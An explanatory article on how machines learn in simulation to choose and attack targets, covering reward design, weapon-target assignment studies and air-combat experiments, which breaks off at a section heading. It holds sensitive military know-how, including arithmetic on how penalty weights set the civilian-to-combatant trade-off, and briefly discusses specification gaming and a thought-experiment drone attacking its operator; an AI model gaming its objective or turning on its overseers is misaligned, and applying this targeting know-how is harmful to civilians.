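# Machines Trained in Simulation to Choose and Engage Targets: How the Training Works and What Its Objectives Miss

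## How a machine learns when to attack from simulated situations

A learned engagement policy is a rule, learned through practice rather than written by a programmer, that a machine uses to choose whether, when and what to attack. The machine is usually software controlling a simulated aircraft, vehicle or drone. It plays through many simulated fights, a formula scores them, and a learning algorithm changes the rule so that later fights score higher. This process of training by trial and error to maximise a total score is called reinforcement learning. Much of the open military research concerns air combat, where the method drew wide attention through the AlphaDogfight Trials, a 2020 contest between AI pilots in simulated fighters.

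Learned engagement policies and autonomous weapons overlap, but neither implies the other. The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the main American policy on the subject, defines an autonomous weapon system as a weapon that can choose and attack targets by itself after a person has switched it on. The definition depends on what the weapon does, so it also covers weapons that never learned anything. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026), in the online journal Just Security, gives the example of the Israeli Harpy drone, which arguably qualifies because it could find and destroy radar transmitters by itself from the early 1990s. Conversely, a policy learned in simulation may only recommend a shot for a person to approve.

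### Three jobs within one engagement

An engagement is a sequence of steps that ends in an attack. Military writers call it the "detect-to-engage" sequence or the kill chain. Robert Work, a former US Deputy Secretary of Defense, describes the steps in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), a paper for the think tank CNAS. A sensor detects an object and the system tracks it. A person or machine identifies the object, ranks it against other possible targets, and decides when to fire. The munition then steers itself onto the target.

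For training, these steps fall into three jobs. Target recognition means identifying an object as, for example, a tank, a bus or a man with a rifle. Its output is a label or, more usefully, a probability. The engagement choice is whether to attack, hold fire or wait, and which target comes first, based on that output and the rest of the situation. Guidance brings the weapon to the chosen target. American forces used machine guidance in combat as early as May 1943, with the Mk-24 "Fido" torpedo, which homed on the sound of German submarines.

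Accurate guidance can hide a failure to identify the target correctly. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board, after its crew mistook the airliner for an attacker. The guidance worked. In an analysis of operations in Afghanistan, also cited by Work, misidentification accounted for about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused. Human operators made most of those mistakes.

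Current systems divide the work between people and software in different ways. According to Just Security, Anduril's Altius drones can recognise and track targets. The company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that an operator still made the final decision to engage. In Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian raid on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators picked the final targets on their screens, and onboard software could adjust a drone's course after the radio link failed.

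A research simulator can isolate the decision of when to attack almost completely. *BVR Sim* (Sun and Tan, 2026) describes an open-source environment for air combat beyond visual range, in which pilots fight by radar and missile without seeing each other. The policy decides whether to fire. Other code selects the target and the weapon, a missile model handles guidance, and the policy's input data already include each aircraft's team. A policy could therefore become very good at timing shots in this simulator without having to identify who is in the other aircraft.

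### States, actions and rewards

Reinforcement learning represents a fight with a few quantities. One is the state, which is the situation at one moment, including positions, speeds and missiles remaining. A machine's sensors normally give it only part of the state, and engineers call that part the observation. In BVR Sim the observation is a table with 40 numbers for each aircraft or missile.

An action is what the machine does next, and holding fire counts as one. Sun and Tan's policy chooses among 15 changes of heading, 15 of altitude and 9 of speed, and whether to fire, which makes 4,050 possible combinations. In their standard scenarios, it chooses again every 0.4 seconds. In *Temporal Action Representation Learning for Tactical Resource Control and Subsequent Maneuver Generation* (2026), a simulated fighter can use a missile, the gun, a defensive countermeasure or none of them at each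 step, and its score falls slightly with every missile it uses.

The reward is a single number the machine receives after an action, and the reward function is the formula that calculates it. An episode is one simulated situation from start to finish. In *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents*, Dantas, Maximo and Yoneyama (2026) ran episodes with two simulated F-16 fighters on each side. The two sides start facing each other at 25,000 feet, 20 to 60 nautical miles apart. The episode ends when an aircraft is lost, or earlier if a higher-priority part of the flight software takes control.

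A policy, written π, is the rule that links each state to an action. The learning problem, which Toubman (2020), in *Calculated Moves*, a doctoral thesis on computer-controlled opponents for training fighter pilots, sets out in its standard form, is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward. For an episode of n steps that total is

J(π) = E[ r₁ + γ r₂ + γ² r₃ + … + γⁿ⁻¹ rₙ ]

Here r₁ is the reward after the first action, r₂ the reward after the second, and so on. E stands for the average over many episodes, since chance affects whether a missile hits and what the opponent does. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that makes rewards count for less the later they arrive. A delay of 100 steps cuts a reward to about 37% of its original value at γ = 0.99, and to almost nothing at γ = 0.9.

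The designer has to express every goal through the r terms. Sun and Tan calculate theirs as a weighted sum of scores for things such as tracking geometry, altitude, missile launches, hits, survival and final victory. Setting a weight to zero removes that score. None of the scores covers harm to bystanders. That is reasonable in a simulator where one team of aircraft fights another, but a policy trained this way would have learned nothing about whether to attack or avoid airliners.

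### Act, be scored, adjust, repeat

Training typically starts from a policy that acts more or less at random. The machine observes the state and acts, the simulator computes the consequences, and the reward function returns a number. The learning algorithm then adjusts the policy so that actions that led to high total reward become more likely. This cycle repeats at each step until the episode ends, and then a new episode begins.

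Toubman explains the adjustment through Q-learning, an older algorithm on which newer ones build. The machine keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total future reward from taking action a in state s. After each action it updates that estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Each update moves the estimate part of the way towards the reward r plus the discounted value of the best action a′ in the new state s′. The learning rate η (eta) sets how far it moves. Suppose the estimate for firing at a certain sort of radar contact is 4 and η is 0.1. A shot hits the wrong aircraft, ends the episode and scores −90. The error is −94, so the estimate falls by 9.4 to −5.4, which is below the score of 0 for holding fire. Later successes raise the estimate again, and over thousands of shots it hovers around the average result. The machine also picks a random action a small fraction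 of the time, because otherwise it would never retry an action whose estimate was wrongly low.

Large problems have too many states for a table of estimates, so neural networks now produce the estimates and generalise from one state to similar ones. *Mastering the Digital Art of War* (2024), a thesis on agents for combat simulations, lists this generalisation as one of the method's difficulties, along with exploration and credit assignment. Credit assignment means working out which action led to a result. If a missile hits 40 seconds after launch and the policy acts every 0.4 seconds, it makes about 100 more decisions between the launch and the reward. The problem is worse when the reward depends only on the final result. Toubman's first reward function gave 1 for a win and 0 for anything else. With such a function, an untrained agent may fight for a long time before it receives any reward.

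The common remedy is reward shaping, which adds points for intermediate steps so that learning does not depend only on the final result. In *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a kill earns a higher reward the more the attack comes from behind, and another term encourages the agent to approach the enemy. Dantas and colleagues rewarded only intermediate steps, with no term for a kill. Their formula rewards the team for facing opponents who are facing away, and for having the speed to exploit that position.

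Brazilian fighter pilots who watched recordings of the result recognised mutual support and coordinated manoeuvres from their own training. Shaping can apparently produce sensible behaviour, but the pilots judged it by eye and did not measure success in combat. Toubman explains that badly chosen intermediate points can produce a policy that collects them without getting nearer to the real goal. Dantas and colleagues saw a similar problem in informal tests. When each aircraft earned points for its own position, the agents pursued conflicting goals and left the formation uncovered, so the researchers gave the final score to the team as a whole.

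What the machine learns also depends on its opponents. The enemy aircraft in the Brazilian experiments followed fixed, expert-written rules, and Dantas and colleagues caution that the policy may have adapted to a predictable adversary. They list self-play as future work, and BVR Sim supports it. In self-play, an agent trains against copies and earlier versions of itself, so its opponents improve as it does. But in a two-team simulator, the agent still meets only friends and enemies, never neutral parties.

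### Why the fights are simulated

Machines learn when to attack in simulation because real engagements are few and dangerous, and the records are often secret. Dantas and colleagues write that interaction data for aircraft in general are scarce, expensive to collect and, in defence, often classified. Reinforcement learning also works by letting the machine make mistakes, and an untrained policy will repeatedly waste missiles and lose aircraft, which is acceptable only in a simulator.

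Simulators are also fast. On one desktop processor, BVR Sim runs a one-against-one fight at about 104 simulated seconds per real second, so an hour of computing yields more than four days of combat. The Brazilian agents trained for 500,000 steps of roughly five seconds each, or about 700 hours of flying. This training took between six and seven hours with the most successful of the four algorithms compared.

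Faster simulators are usually less realistic. *Exploring reinforcement learning for incident response in autonomous military vehicles* (2024) reports on two simulators for an unmanned ground vehicle that was learning to respond to incidents, though not to attack. In the stripped-down simulator, a simple algorithm completed 1,000 episodes in one to two minutes. The realistic simulator runs in real time, and a single episode took that long, so 1,000 would have taken 17 to 33 hours. The plan was therefore to train in the stripped-down simulator, test in the realistic one, and only then move to the vehicle.

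### Written rules and imitation

The older way to make a weapon choose targets is to write the rule by hand. According to CNAS, American autonomous weapons compare what their sensors detect with a library of approved targets and do not attack anything outside it. Designers also limit the area and duration of the search. The CAPTOR mine of 1979 ignored surface ships and released its torpedo only when it detected a hostile submarine. People can read and debate such a rule before anyone deploys the weapon, but its author has to foresee the cases. LOCAAS, a loitering weapon, could fly out 70 miles and then search 62 square miles for missile launchers, using a target library. It did well in tests, but Pentagon leaders judged the risk of unintended engagements too high and never fielded it.

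The other alternative is imitation, in which the machine learns to reproduce what experts did, so nobody has to write down an objective. Dantas and colleagues tried this with 30 recordings of a Brazilian Air Force pilot flying a pop-up attack in a simulator. In a pop-up attack, the aircraft climbs from low altitude, rolls and dives at a ground target. The researchers' best network explained 97% of the variation in the pilot's control inputs when given full flight data and 67% when given only basic instrument readings.

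*Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) points out that imitation cannot go beyond what people can demonstrate. Designers often want machines to work at speeds and scales that people cannot manage. A policy that imitated past engagement decisions would also reproduce the mistakes in them, and the Afghan figures suggest there are many. A related method, inverse reinforcement learning, uses demonstrations to infer a reward function, but it may infer the wrong one.

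Designers can mix these methods. The Brazilian aircraft ran on a behaviour tree, a branching set of hand-written conditions and manoeuvres, and the researchers replaced only its engagement node with a learned policy. Written rules still controlled collision avoidance, reactions to threats and the return to base. People could therefore inspect most of the system by reading its rules, but not the learned policy that governed how the aircraft fought.

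### A worked example with numbers

Take a machine with a single decision to make. It detects a person, and target recognition supplies a probability p that the person is a combatant. Attacking a combatant earns 10, attacking a civilian costs c, and holding fire earns 0. The expected reward for attacking is

10p − c(1 − p)

The machine attacks when this exceeds the 0 it would get for holding fire. Rearranging gives the condition

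p > c / (10 + c)

| Penalty c for attacking a civilian | The machine attacks when p exceeds | Combatants per civilian among those it attacks at exactly that p |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no minimum |
| 10 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 90 | 0.9 | 9 |
| 990 | 0.99 | 99 |

The learner finds the threshold from its average reward, without anyone programming it. When c is 90, firing at people whose p is 0.8 gives an average reward of 8 − 18 = −10 per attack, so the learner learns to hold fire. When p is 0.95, the average is 9.5 − 4.5 = 5, so it learns to fire.

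In the first row, the designer left civilians out of the score, so any p above zero justifies an attack, and the software has no fault for a tester to find. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001), a standard source for thresholds of this kind, shows more generally that if a false positive carries no higher penalty than a correct negative, the best policy is to label everything positive.

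Whoever sets the penalty therefore chooses how many dead combatants the training treats as equal to one dead civilian. At c = 90 the number is nine, because ten attacks at p = 0.9 earn 90 points and lose 90 on average. Elkan shows that multiplying every payoff by the same positive number leaves every decision unchanged, so only the ratios between payoffs matter. A penalty of 1,000 puts the threshold at only about 0.09 if the reward for each combatant is 10,000.

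The designer also chooses the score of zero for holding fire. If the machine instead loses 20 points for letting a combatant go, the condition becomes p > c/(30 + c), and at c = 90 the threshold drops from 0.9 to 0.75. A designer who wanted a more "decisive" machine could lower the threshold this way without changing the penalty for shooting civilians. Official policy does not require a penalty so large that the machine never fires. The Department of Defense directive says that minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission's objectives, and that it does not mean never engaging. The word "acceptable" implies some trade-off between unintended engagements and mission objectives, but the definition gives no number for it.

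The discount factor, γ, affects whether the machine waits for more information before attacking. Suppose p is 0.95 and c is 90, so that attacking now is worth 5, and that waiting one step would reveal for certain who the person is, with no chance of escape. Waiting is then worth 9.5γ, because it gives a 95% chance of 10 points one step later. The machine waits if γ is above roughly 0.53 and otherwise shoots. With γ at 0.99, waiting up to 63 steps for the same certainty would still be worth more than attacking immediately. A designer may choose γ to keep learning stable, but that choice also determines how long the machine will wait to be sure.

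This arithmetic assumes that p is right. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025) derives the threshold for any set of four payoffs and analyses what happens when the probabilities are wrong, noting that modern neural networks tend to be overconfident. If only 85% of the people given a p of 0.95 are combatants, attacking them scores an average of −5 in the example, not the +5 the machine calculated. Recalibration, which corrects the stated probabilities against observed frequencies, removes this error on average but can leave the probabilities wrong for some subgroups. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) adds the option of abstaining in uncertain cases and passing the decision to a person. Doing so during an engagement takes time, so the score would also have to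 account for the delay.

### When a high score misleads

Specification gaming means earning a high score in a way the designer did not intend. Rudner and Toner explain it by distinguishing what the designer wants, the formula the designer writes as a stand-in, and what the system does. Training measures behaviour only against the formula, and the algorithm searches for whatever scores well. A capable learner may therefore exploit any difference between the formula and what the designer wants.

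The transfer gap, which engineers also call the sim-to-real gap, is the loss or change of performance when a policy moves from the simulator to the real world. *AGAMOTTO* (2026), a paper on software for evaluating tactical plans, lists it as a current problem of military simulations. Some of its causes are clear from how the simulation is set up. For example, the Brazilian agents learned at constant altitude, so Dantas and colleagues make no claim about fights in three dimensions.

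A common countermeasure is domain randomisation, in which designers vary the simulator's conditions during training so that real conditions fall within the range the policy has already encountered. BVR Sim can do this by drawing different aircraft types at the start of each episode. A policy trained only on the F-16 won an average of 45.5% of its fights in four other aircraft in the same simulator, even after Sun and Tan had adapted the flight controllers to each type.

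Randomisation helps only with the conditions that somebody thought to vary, and it is easy to overlook the proportion of combatants. Suppose half of the people in the simulator are combatants, and the recognition software learns to give accurate probabilities for that mix. A reading of 0.9 means odds of nine to one. Since the starting odds were even, the evidence multiplied them by nine. In a town where one person in ten is a combatant, the starting odds are one to nine, so the same evidence makes them even, and the true probability is 0.5. Elkan proves the general formula for this correction, but applying it requires knowing the new proportion. Without the correction, the software still gives 0.9. If c is below 90, the machine attacks, and half of the people it attacks on that reading are civilians.

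## Assigning weapons to targets: a classic military calculation, now learned

In the threshold example above, a machine with one contact in view compared an expected gain with an expected loss. The decision is harder with several weapons and several targets, because a weapon fired at one target cannot be used on another. Operations researchers, who apply mathematics to planning, call this the weapon-target assignment problem and have studied it since the 1950s. Some engagement policies are now trained on its standard objective.

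*On Solving Large Scale Dynamic Weapon Target Assignment Problems* (Pytlak, Kisiel and colleagues, 2026) places weapon-target assignment after threat assessment and target selection, so it starts with a list of targets already chosen.

### The textbook objective

Each target j on the list has a value Vⱼ. Each pairing of a weapon i with a target j has a probability pᵢⱼ that the weapon destroys the target. The variable xᵢⱼ is 1 if weapon i fires at target j and 0 if it does not. The planner chooses the x's that minimise

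Σⱼ Vⱼ × Πᵢ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^xᵢⱼ

The product Π is the probability that target j survives every weapon fired at it, assuming each shot succeeds or fails independently. Multiplying by Vⱼ gives the target's expected surviving value, and Σ adds these values over all targets. In the basic version, every weapon must go to exactly one target.

In this formula, p is the probability of destroying a target, whereas in the threshold example it was the probability that a person was a combatant. The formula treats everything on the list as certain to be a target.

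Suppose target A is worth 10 and target B is worth 8. Weapon 1 destroys A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.7. Weapon 2 destroys A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.2. There are four possible assignments.

| Assignment | Expected surviving value | The same if A is worth 20 | Chance of destroying both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon 1 at A, weapon 2 at B | 2 + 6.4 = 8.4 | 10.4 | 0.16 |
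| Weapon 2 at A, weapon 1 at B | 4 + 2.4 = 6.4 | 10.4 | 0.42 |
| Both at A | 0.8 + 8 = 8.8 | 9.6 | 0 |
| Both at B | 10 + 1.92 = 11.92 | 21.92 | 0 |

Firing the better weapon at the more valuable target leaves 8.4. Swapping the weapons leaves only 6.4, because weapon 2 is nearly useless against B. If someone enters A's value as 20, however, the best assignment is to fire both weapons at A and ignore B, even though the weapons and targets are the same. The best assignment changes once A's value passes 17.5.

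If A and B are missiles heading for the same ship, the last column may matter more than the others. With A at 20, the assignment with the lowest surviving value is certain to let B through. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Meeting Uncertain Threats with Feedback*, point out that a single missile getting through can be catastrophic. They replace the classic objective with three others: the expected time to clear all threats, the probability of clearing them by a deadline, and the number of useful shots before that deadline. *Distributed Marginal Return* (2026) lists earlier models that maximised destruction, protected the defender's own assets or reduced the cost of the weapons used.

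### Why the best assignment can be slow to find

Two weapons and two targets allow four assignments. Ten of each allow ten billion, and 20 weapons against 12 targets allow about 4 × 10²¹. Scoring each pairing and adding the scores does not work, because a weapon achieves less when another fires at the same target. In the example, weapon 2 takes 6 points off A's surviving value when it fires alone, but only 1.2 if weapon 1 also fires at A. The problem is NP-complete, which means roughly that nobody knows a method that stays fast on every large case.

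Exact methods have nevertheless improved a great deal. *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for the Weapon-Target Assignment Problem* reported optimal solutions for up to 80 weapons and 80 targets. Bertsimas and Paskov (2025), in *Solving Large-Scale Weapon Target Assignment Problems in Seconds Using Branch-Price-And-Cut*, solved problems with 10,000 of each on a laptop and took seconds on cases that had previously taken hours. When Pytlak and colleagues ran that method on a desktop processor, 400 weapons and 400 targets took about half a second, and 10,000 of each took about three minutes. The problem is harder when weapons outnumber targets, and a case with 7,500 weapons and 5,000 targets took almost 20 minutes.

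These times are for the static problem, in which all weapons fire at once. In the dynamic version, the defender fires, looks at the result and fires again. Suppose the defender in the example has time to do this, and A is worth 10. The best plan is to fire weapon 2 at A first. If it hits, weapon 1 goes to B, leaving an expected value of 2.4. If it misses, weapon 1 also goes to A, leaving an expected value of 10. The average is 5.44, compared with 6.4 for firing both at once.

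To find that plan, the planner had to work out a response to each possible result of the first shot. With twenty targets, there are more than a million possible combinations of which survive and which are destroyed, and each needs its own plan for the remaining weapons. New targets may also appear, so the planner has to consider how many weapons to hold back.

Pytlak and colleagues avoid most of this work by solving the problem again in each round, using only the targets and weapons that remain. In simulations with 400 of each, three rounds of firing left about 1,300 points of target value, compared with about 2,460 after a single salvo. Around 40 targets survived either way, but those left after three rounds were less valuable. With 20 weapons against 80 targets, checking results between rounds made almost no difference. No new targets appeared after the first round in these tests. The researchers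 say that how to account fully for uncertainty remains an open problem.

### Three studies with learned policies and language models

Most of the computing for a learned policy happens during training. The trained network then turns a description of the situation into an assignment in milliseconds.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Weapons to Targets Assignment in a Hypersonic strike* (Gaudet, Drozd and Furfaro, 2023) simulates an attack in which 10 to 20 hypersonic weapons approach 4 to 12 targets, and defenders intercept many of the weapons on the way. The weapons can detect the targets only in the last 8 to 16 seconds of flight. The reward is proportional to the total value of the targets destroyed.

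Over 30,000 simulated strikes, the researchers compared the policy with a general-purpose solver working on the textbook problem and with a simple hand-written rule that spread the weapons out while favouring valuable targets. Under standard conditions, the policy's median score was 92% of the solver's, and the rule's was 62%. When the researchers changed the strength of the defences, the sensor errors or the starting range, the policy still reached 89% to 94%. The policy took about 1.5 milliseconds per assignment, while the solver took about two seconds.

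That thousandfold advantage in speed depends heavily on which solver the policy is compared with. In tests by Pytlak and colleagues, Bertsimas and Paskov's specialised method solved a case with 20 weapons and 10 targets exactly in about 5 milliseconds. The comparison is rough because the test cases and computers differ, but speed alone no longer seems a strong reason to learn a static assignment. Gaudet and colleagues mention a better reason, which is that a policy trained in a realistic simulator might beat the solver. Such a simulator can include effects that the solver's formula can only approximate, such as interception odds that depend on a weapon's path.

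*Artificial Intelligence in Combat Decision-making* (Oh, Byeon and colleagues, 2025) studies defence in simulated missile exchanges between ships and between ground launchers. The policy uses a graph neural network, which processes a set of objects and the links between them. The objects are the defender's own ship or launcher, the threats and the interceptors in flight. The network accepts any number of objects, so the same trained policy can handle fights of different sizes.

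These researchers dropped the textbook objective, the total value of destroyed targets, because, they write, it is "difficult to accurately assess" in real combat, whereas a ship's survival is measurable. They judged the policy by how often its side took no hits. To shape the reward, they added a point for every interception to a bonus for stopping everything. They proved that, if the bonus is large enough, the extra points cannot make a worse policy score higher than a better one. Few examples of reward shaping come with such a guarantee, although in practice the researchers chose the size of the bonus by tuning.

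The table shows the share of simulated fights in which the defenders took no hits. The tuned rules choose targets partly at random, and a genetic algorithm optimises their settings by repeatedly selecting the best candidates and varying them. The fixed rules always choose by one factor, such as the threat's distance or speed.

| Scenario | Learned policy | Best tuned rule | Best random choice | Best fixed rule |
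|---|---|---|---|---|
| One launcher against several | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| One ship against several | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.11 |
| Several ships, relatively few enemies | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Several ships, relatively many enemies | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.47 |

The learned policy beat the best tuned rule in every test, by 4 to 8 percentage points. It also beat earlier reinforcement learning designs retrained on the same scenarios, the best of which levelled off at about 0.4, while the new policy passed 0.7. The fixed rules are a weak benchmark, since they did worse than random choice. This may be because a rule such as "nearest first" keeps directing fire at the same threat while others get through.

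Oh and colleagues did not compare their policy with an exact solver or with spreading fire evenly, which would have been a harder test. Hong (2026) proves in *On the problem of assigning multiple interceptors over multiple aerial threats* that spreading fire evenly is the best strategy when identical interceptors are fired in one salvo at identical threats. Chen and colleagues found that it also does well over repeated rounds against threats of unequal difficulty, particularly when firing capacity grows with the number of threats. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees their policy's performance in other conditions.

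A language model can also assign weapons to targets without being trained for the task. In *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making*, a study from the German Aerospace Center, Autenrieb and Ostermann (2025) gave GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, a written description of a simulated attack. The description included distances, closing speeds, threat levels and the priorities of three protected sites. The model matched each of ten interceptors to one of ten incoming targets, and a conventional guidance law steered the interceptors.

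All ten targets were intercepted before reaching the sites. Autenrieb and Ostermann report similar results from three classical baselines: the Hungarian algorithm (which solves simple one-to-one matching exactly), mixed-integer programming and an auction method. Each reply took one to two seconds, which they consider fast enough because such systems update assignments at about that interval.

The evidence is thin, however. It comes from one scenario, in which the targets did not manoeuvre. In the published procedure, the Hungarian algorithm supplies the first assignment, and the model is prompted to keep the previous assignment unless a change is clearly better. A model that only repeated the assignment it was given might therefore have done just as well. The researchers present the work as a proof of concept and plan a more thorough comparison.

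### Target values and other assumptions

The studies treat the target values as inputs. Gaudet and colleagues drew them at random from a few levels, the lowest being 1 and the highest between 10 and 15. Autenrieb and Ostermann wrote threat levels and site priorities into the prompt. They emphasise that the language model needs no hand-tuned weights, but this is true only of the weights that balance factors such as distance and priority. Someone still has to set each site's priority, for example 0.9 for one and 0.4 for another.

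In a working system, some of the numbers may come from software. Pytlak and colleagues describe threat assessment models that classify an aircraft or missile and infer its intent from its path and its distance from the defended zone. The assignment step cannot check their output, so any error in the values becomes part of the objective. A better solver or a longer training run will only optimize the wrong objective more efficiently. In the earlier example, changing A's value from 10 to 20 was enough to leave B unattacked.

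Valuing targets one by one also assumes that their values add up. Suppose an army can retreat over either of two bridges. Destroying only one achieves little, but it earns half the points under the textbook objective. Gaudet and colleagues define the effectiveness of a strike as the total value of destroyed targets, so a high score would not show whether the strike had stopped a retreat or otherwise changed the battle.

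The textbook formula counts only the survival of listed targets, not harm to bystanders, so an attack beside a school scores the same as one in a desert. A planner could add a penalty for each pairing of weapon and target, since a large warhead endangers more people than a small one. If each shot at B in the example carried a 5-point penalty for the danger to nearby houses, splitting the weapons would score 6.4 instead of 11.4, and the best assignment would be to fire both at A, which scores 8.8. The planner could also forbid a pairing outright, and Pytlak and colleagues note that one of their methods makes it easy to add constraints. The formula can therefore take bystanders into account, but someone has to supply the penalties and prohibitions.

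The formula needs a similar addition before weapons can hold fire. The basic version requires every weapon to fire. Pytlak and colleagues say nobody does this in practice, for economic reasons. The model by Chen and colleagues likewise uses its full firing capacity in every round, and Autenrieb and Ostermann's prompt requires a target for every interceptor. Dropping the requirement alone would change nothing, because any shot with some chance of success lowers the expected surviving value. If weapon 1 is already firing at B, adding weapon 2 improves the total by only 0.48, but under the textbook objective that still scores better than leaving weapon 2 idle.

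Holding fire can score better than shooting only if each shot carries a penalty. *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2026) allows targets to go unattacked and treats the cost of the weapons as a second objective. With a penalty of 1 point per shot, weapon 2 would stay unused in the case just described. Oh and colleagues gave their policy an explicit option to do nothing, but no reward for sparing people. In tests on one ground scenario, it used its long-range interceptors early and kept 95% of its short-range ones, apparently as a last line of defence.

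The scenarios in these studies, like the two-team fights in BVR Sim, contained no neutral parties, so a policy could hardly have learned to avoid attacking them. The simulated world of Oh and colleagues consists of the defenders, their interceptors and the enemy, with decoys as the only false targets. Gaudet and colleagues did include sensor errors, but these only moved a target's apparent value up or down one level. They did not test whether a policy would mistake a bus for a missile launcher, because the simulation contained no buses. The reported scores therefore do not measure how often these policies would attack something they should leave alone.

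### Why missile defence suits the objective

Supporters of this approach can reply that the criticism does not apply to missile defense. When a salvo of missiles is approaching a ship, every target is hostile and has nobody aboard, and failing to fire leads to deaths on the defending side. A person may not have time to compare thousands of possible assignments. The values assigned to the targets are also easier to justify, because they can reflect the damage each missile would do.

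*Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense* (Palmas, 2025) uses an objective of this kind. Fifty simulated attack drones fly towards three protected zones, and a learned policy picks targets for four defensive weapons. The reward is zero unless a drone gets through, which brings a penalty proportional to the drone's explosive power multiplied by the value of the zone it hits. Over hundreds of simulated attacks, the zones suffered less damage on average under the learned policy than under a hand-written rule. Palmas proposes the policy as decision support for a human operator or a downstream control system. Someone still has to choose the zone values, here 2, 5 and 10, but they concern places that the defender is responsible for protecting and presumably knows well.

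This reply is convincing for Palmas's drones and for the ten incoming targets in the German study. It does not cover the hypersonic strike, where the machine picks targets on enemy territory or at sea. It only partly covers the work of Oh and colleagues, because their policy can also fire at the ships or launchers the missiles come from, and real seas contain neutral ships.

Even in missile defence, the reply assumes that the list is correct. Suppose an earlier step gives an aircraft a 10% chance of being a hostile missile worth 10 points, and a planner enters its expected value of 1. The aircraft then drops to the bottom of the list and will probably be left alone if weapons are scarce. But if there is a weapon to spare, the textbook objective still favours firing it, just as a penalty of zero did in the threshold example. The Patriot air defence system shot down friendly aircraft in 2003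 after identifying them as threats, and assigning its interceptors better would not have corrected that mistake.

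## Four simulation experiments on what the score rewards

The weapon-assignment studies mostly tested how well a machine could pursue a given objective. In four other simulation projects, researchers changed the score, or had to repair it, and recorded how the agents' behaviour changed. The projects cover air combat, missions against air defences, soldiers moving under observation, and a drone that follows a target with its camera. The last two mostly involve moving and watching, but their agents learn in the same way as those that shoot. Researchers trained the agents in all four projects, unlike the better-known simulated drone that attacks its operator, which was only a thought experiment.

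### Paying for wins or for good shots

Toubman compared three scores for the same task. Two simulated fighters, a lead and a wingman, learned to defeat a single opponent that followed a fixed script. The learning method, dynamic scripting, gives each aircraft a stock of if-then rules written in advance and uses no neural network. Before a fight, the software draws some of these rules, favouring those with higher weights. After the fight, it raises or lowers the weights according to the score.

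The simplest score gave 1 for a win and 0 for anything else. It comes only at the end of a fight, and it depends on luck because missiles sometimes miss. In this simulator, a missile that has flown up to 50 km always destroys the target it reaches. The chance then falls to 90% at 63 km, 10% at 71 km and zero at 80 km. The score can therefore be 1 for a poor long-range shot that happens to hit and 0 for an excellent shot that happens to miss.

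The second score added intermediate rewards based on knowledge of air combat. A win earned at least 0.75, and up to 1 if the team won quickly and with few missiles. A loss could earn up to 0.25 if the team survived long and fired many missiles, since each missile was at least an opportunity.

The third score rewarded the expected outcome of each shot. During training the missiles did no damage, so the fight continued after a hit. Each missile that reached its target scored its probability of a kill, multiplied by the share of the reward that remained. If the first missile to arrive had a 10% chance, it scored 0.1 and left 0.9. If the second had an 80% chance, it scored 80% of 0.9, or 0.72. The opponent's missiles drew on the same total, so there was an advantage in getting a good shot in first.

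Toubman did 150 training runs, each lasting 100 or 150 fights, for every combination of score and opponent. The table gives the average share of fights the team won by the end of training.

| Opponent's behaviour | Win-only score | Intermediate rewards | Expected outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 71.5% | 72.8% | 79.2% |
| Fires only at close range | 64.5% | 61.0% | 72.3% |
| Evades missiles | 57.1% | 57.4% | 68.3% |
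| Mixed | 60.9% | 58.6% | 66.0% |
| Average | 63.5% | 62.5% | 71.5% |

The expected-outcome score raised the average by 8 percentage points over the win-only score, a relative gain of 12.6%. It did not make learning noticeably faster. The intermediate rewards brought no improvement. Their average was slightly lower than with the win-only score, though the difference was not statistically significant. The team also took longer to learn with them than with the expected-outcome score.

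Toubman blames the two added terms, for missiles and time, and calls the result a reminder of how difficult reward functions are to design. The published formulas suggest a more specific cause. After each fight, the software changed the weights by (r − 0.5) × 100, where r is the score, but never lowered them by more than 25. A loss could score from 0 to 0.25, and every score in that range lowered the weights by 25. The intermediate rewards were supposed to help the team learn from its better defeats, yet every defeat had the same effect as before. The only change was that slow or wasteful victories counted for less, sometimes half as much. If this reading is right, the experiment provides little evidence about whether partial credit for a good defeat can help, because the team never received any.

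*Rewarding Air Combat Behavior in Training Simulations* (Toubman, Roessingh and colleagues, 2015) reports an earlier version of the experiment with a cruder missile model, in which the chance of a kill fell linearly with distance. The expected-outcome score again did best, beating the win-only score by 11% to 15% and the intermediate rewards by 10% to 19%. The advantage therefore held under both missile models, although the same group ran both experiments. The idea is still current. Dantas and colleagues list a probability-of-kill term in the reward as future work.

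Toubman wanted opponents that teach human pilots something, and a score based on good shots still measured this only indirectly. Toubman acknowledges this and recommends finding a way to measure training value directly. The difference mattered in tests for a later experiment with human pilots, where aircraft running the generated scripts sometimes wavered between attacking one opponent and defending against another. Toubman writes that this behavior may have worked quite well in automated fights but was too unlike human flying to be acceptable in pilot training. To fix it, Toubman changed the form of the policy rather than the score, so that an aircraft was always in one definite state, such as attacking, and left it only under set conditions.

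### Missions against air defences

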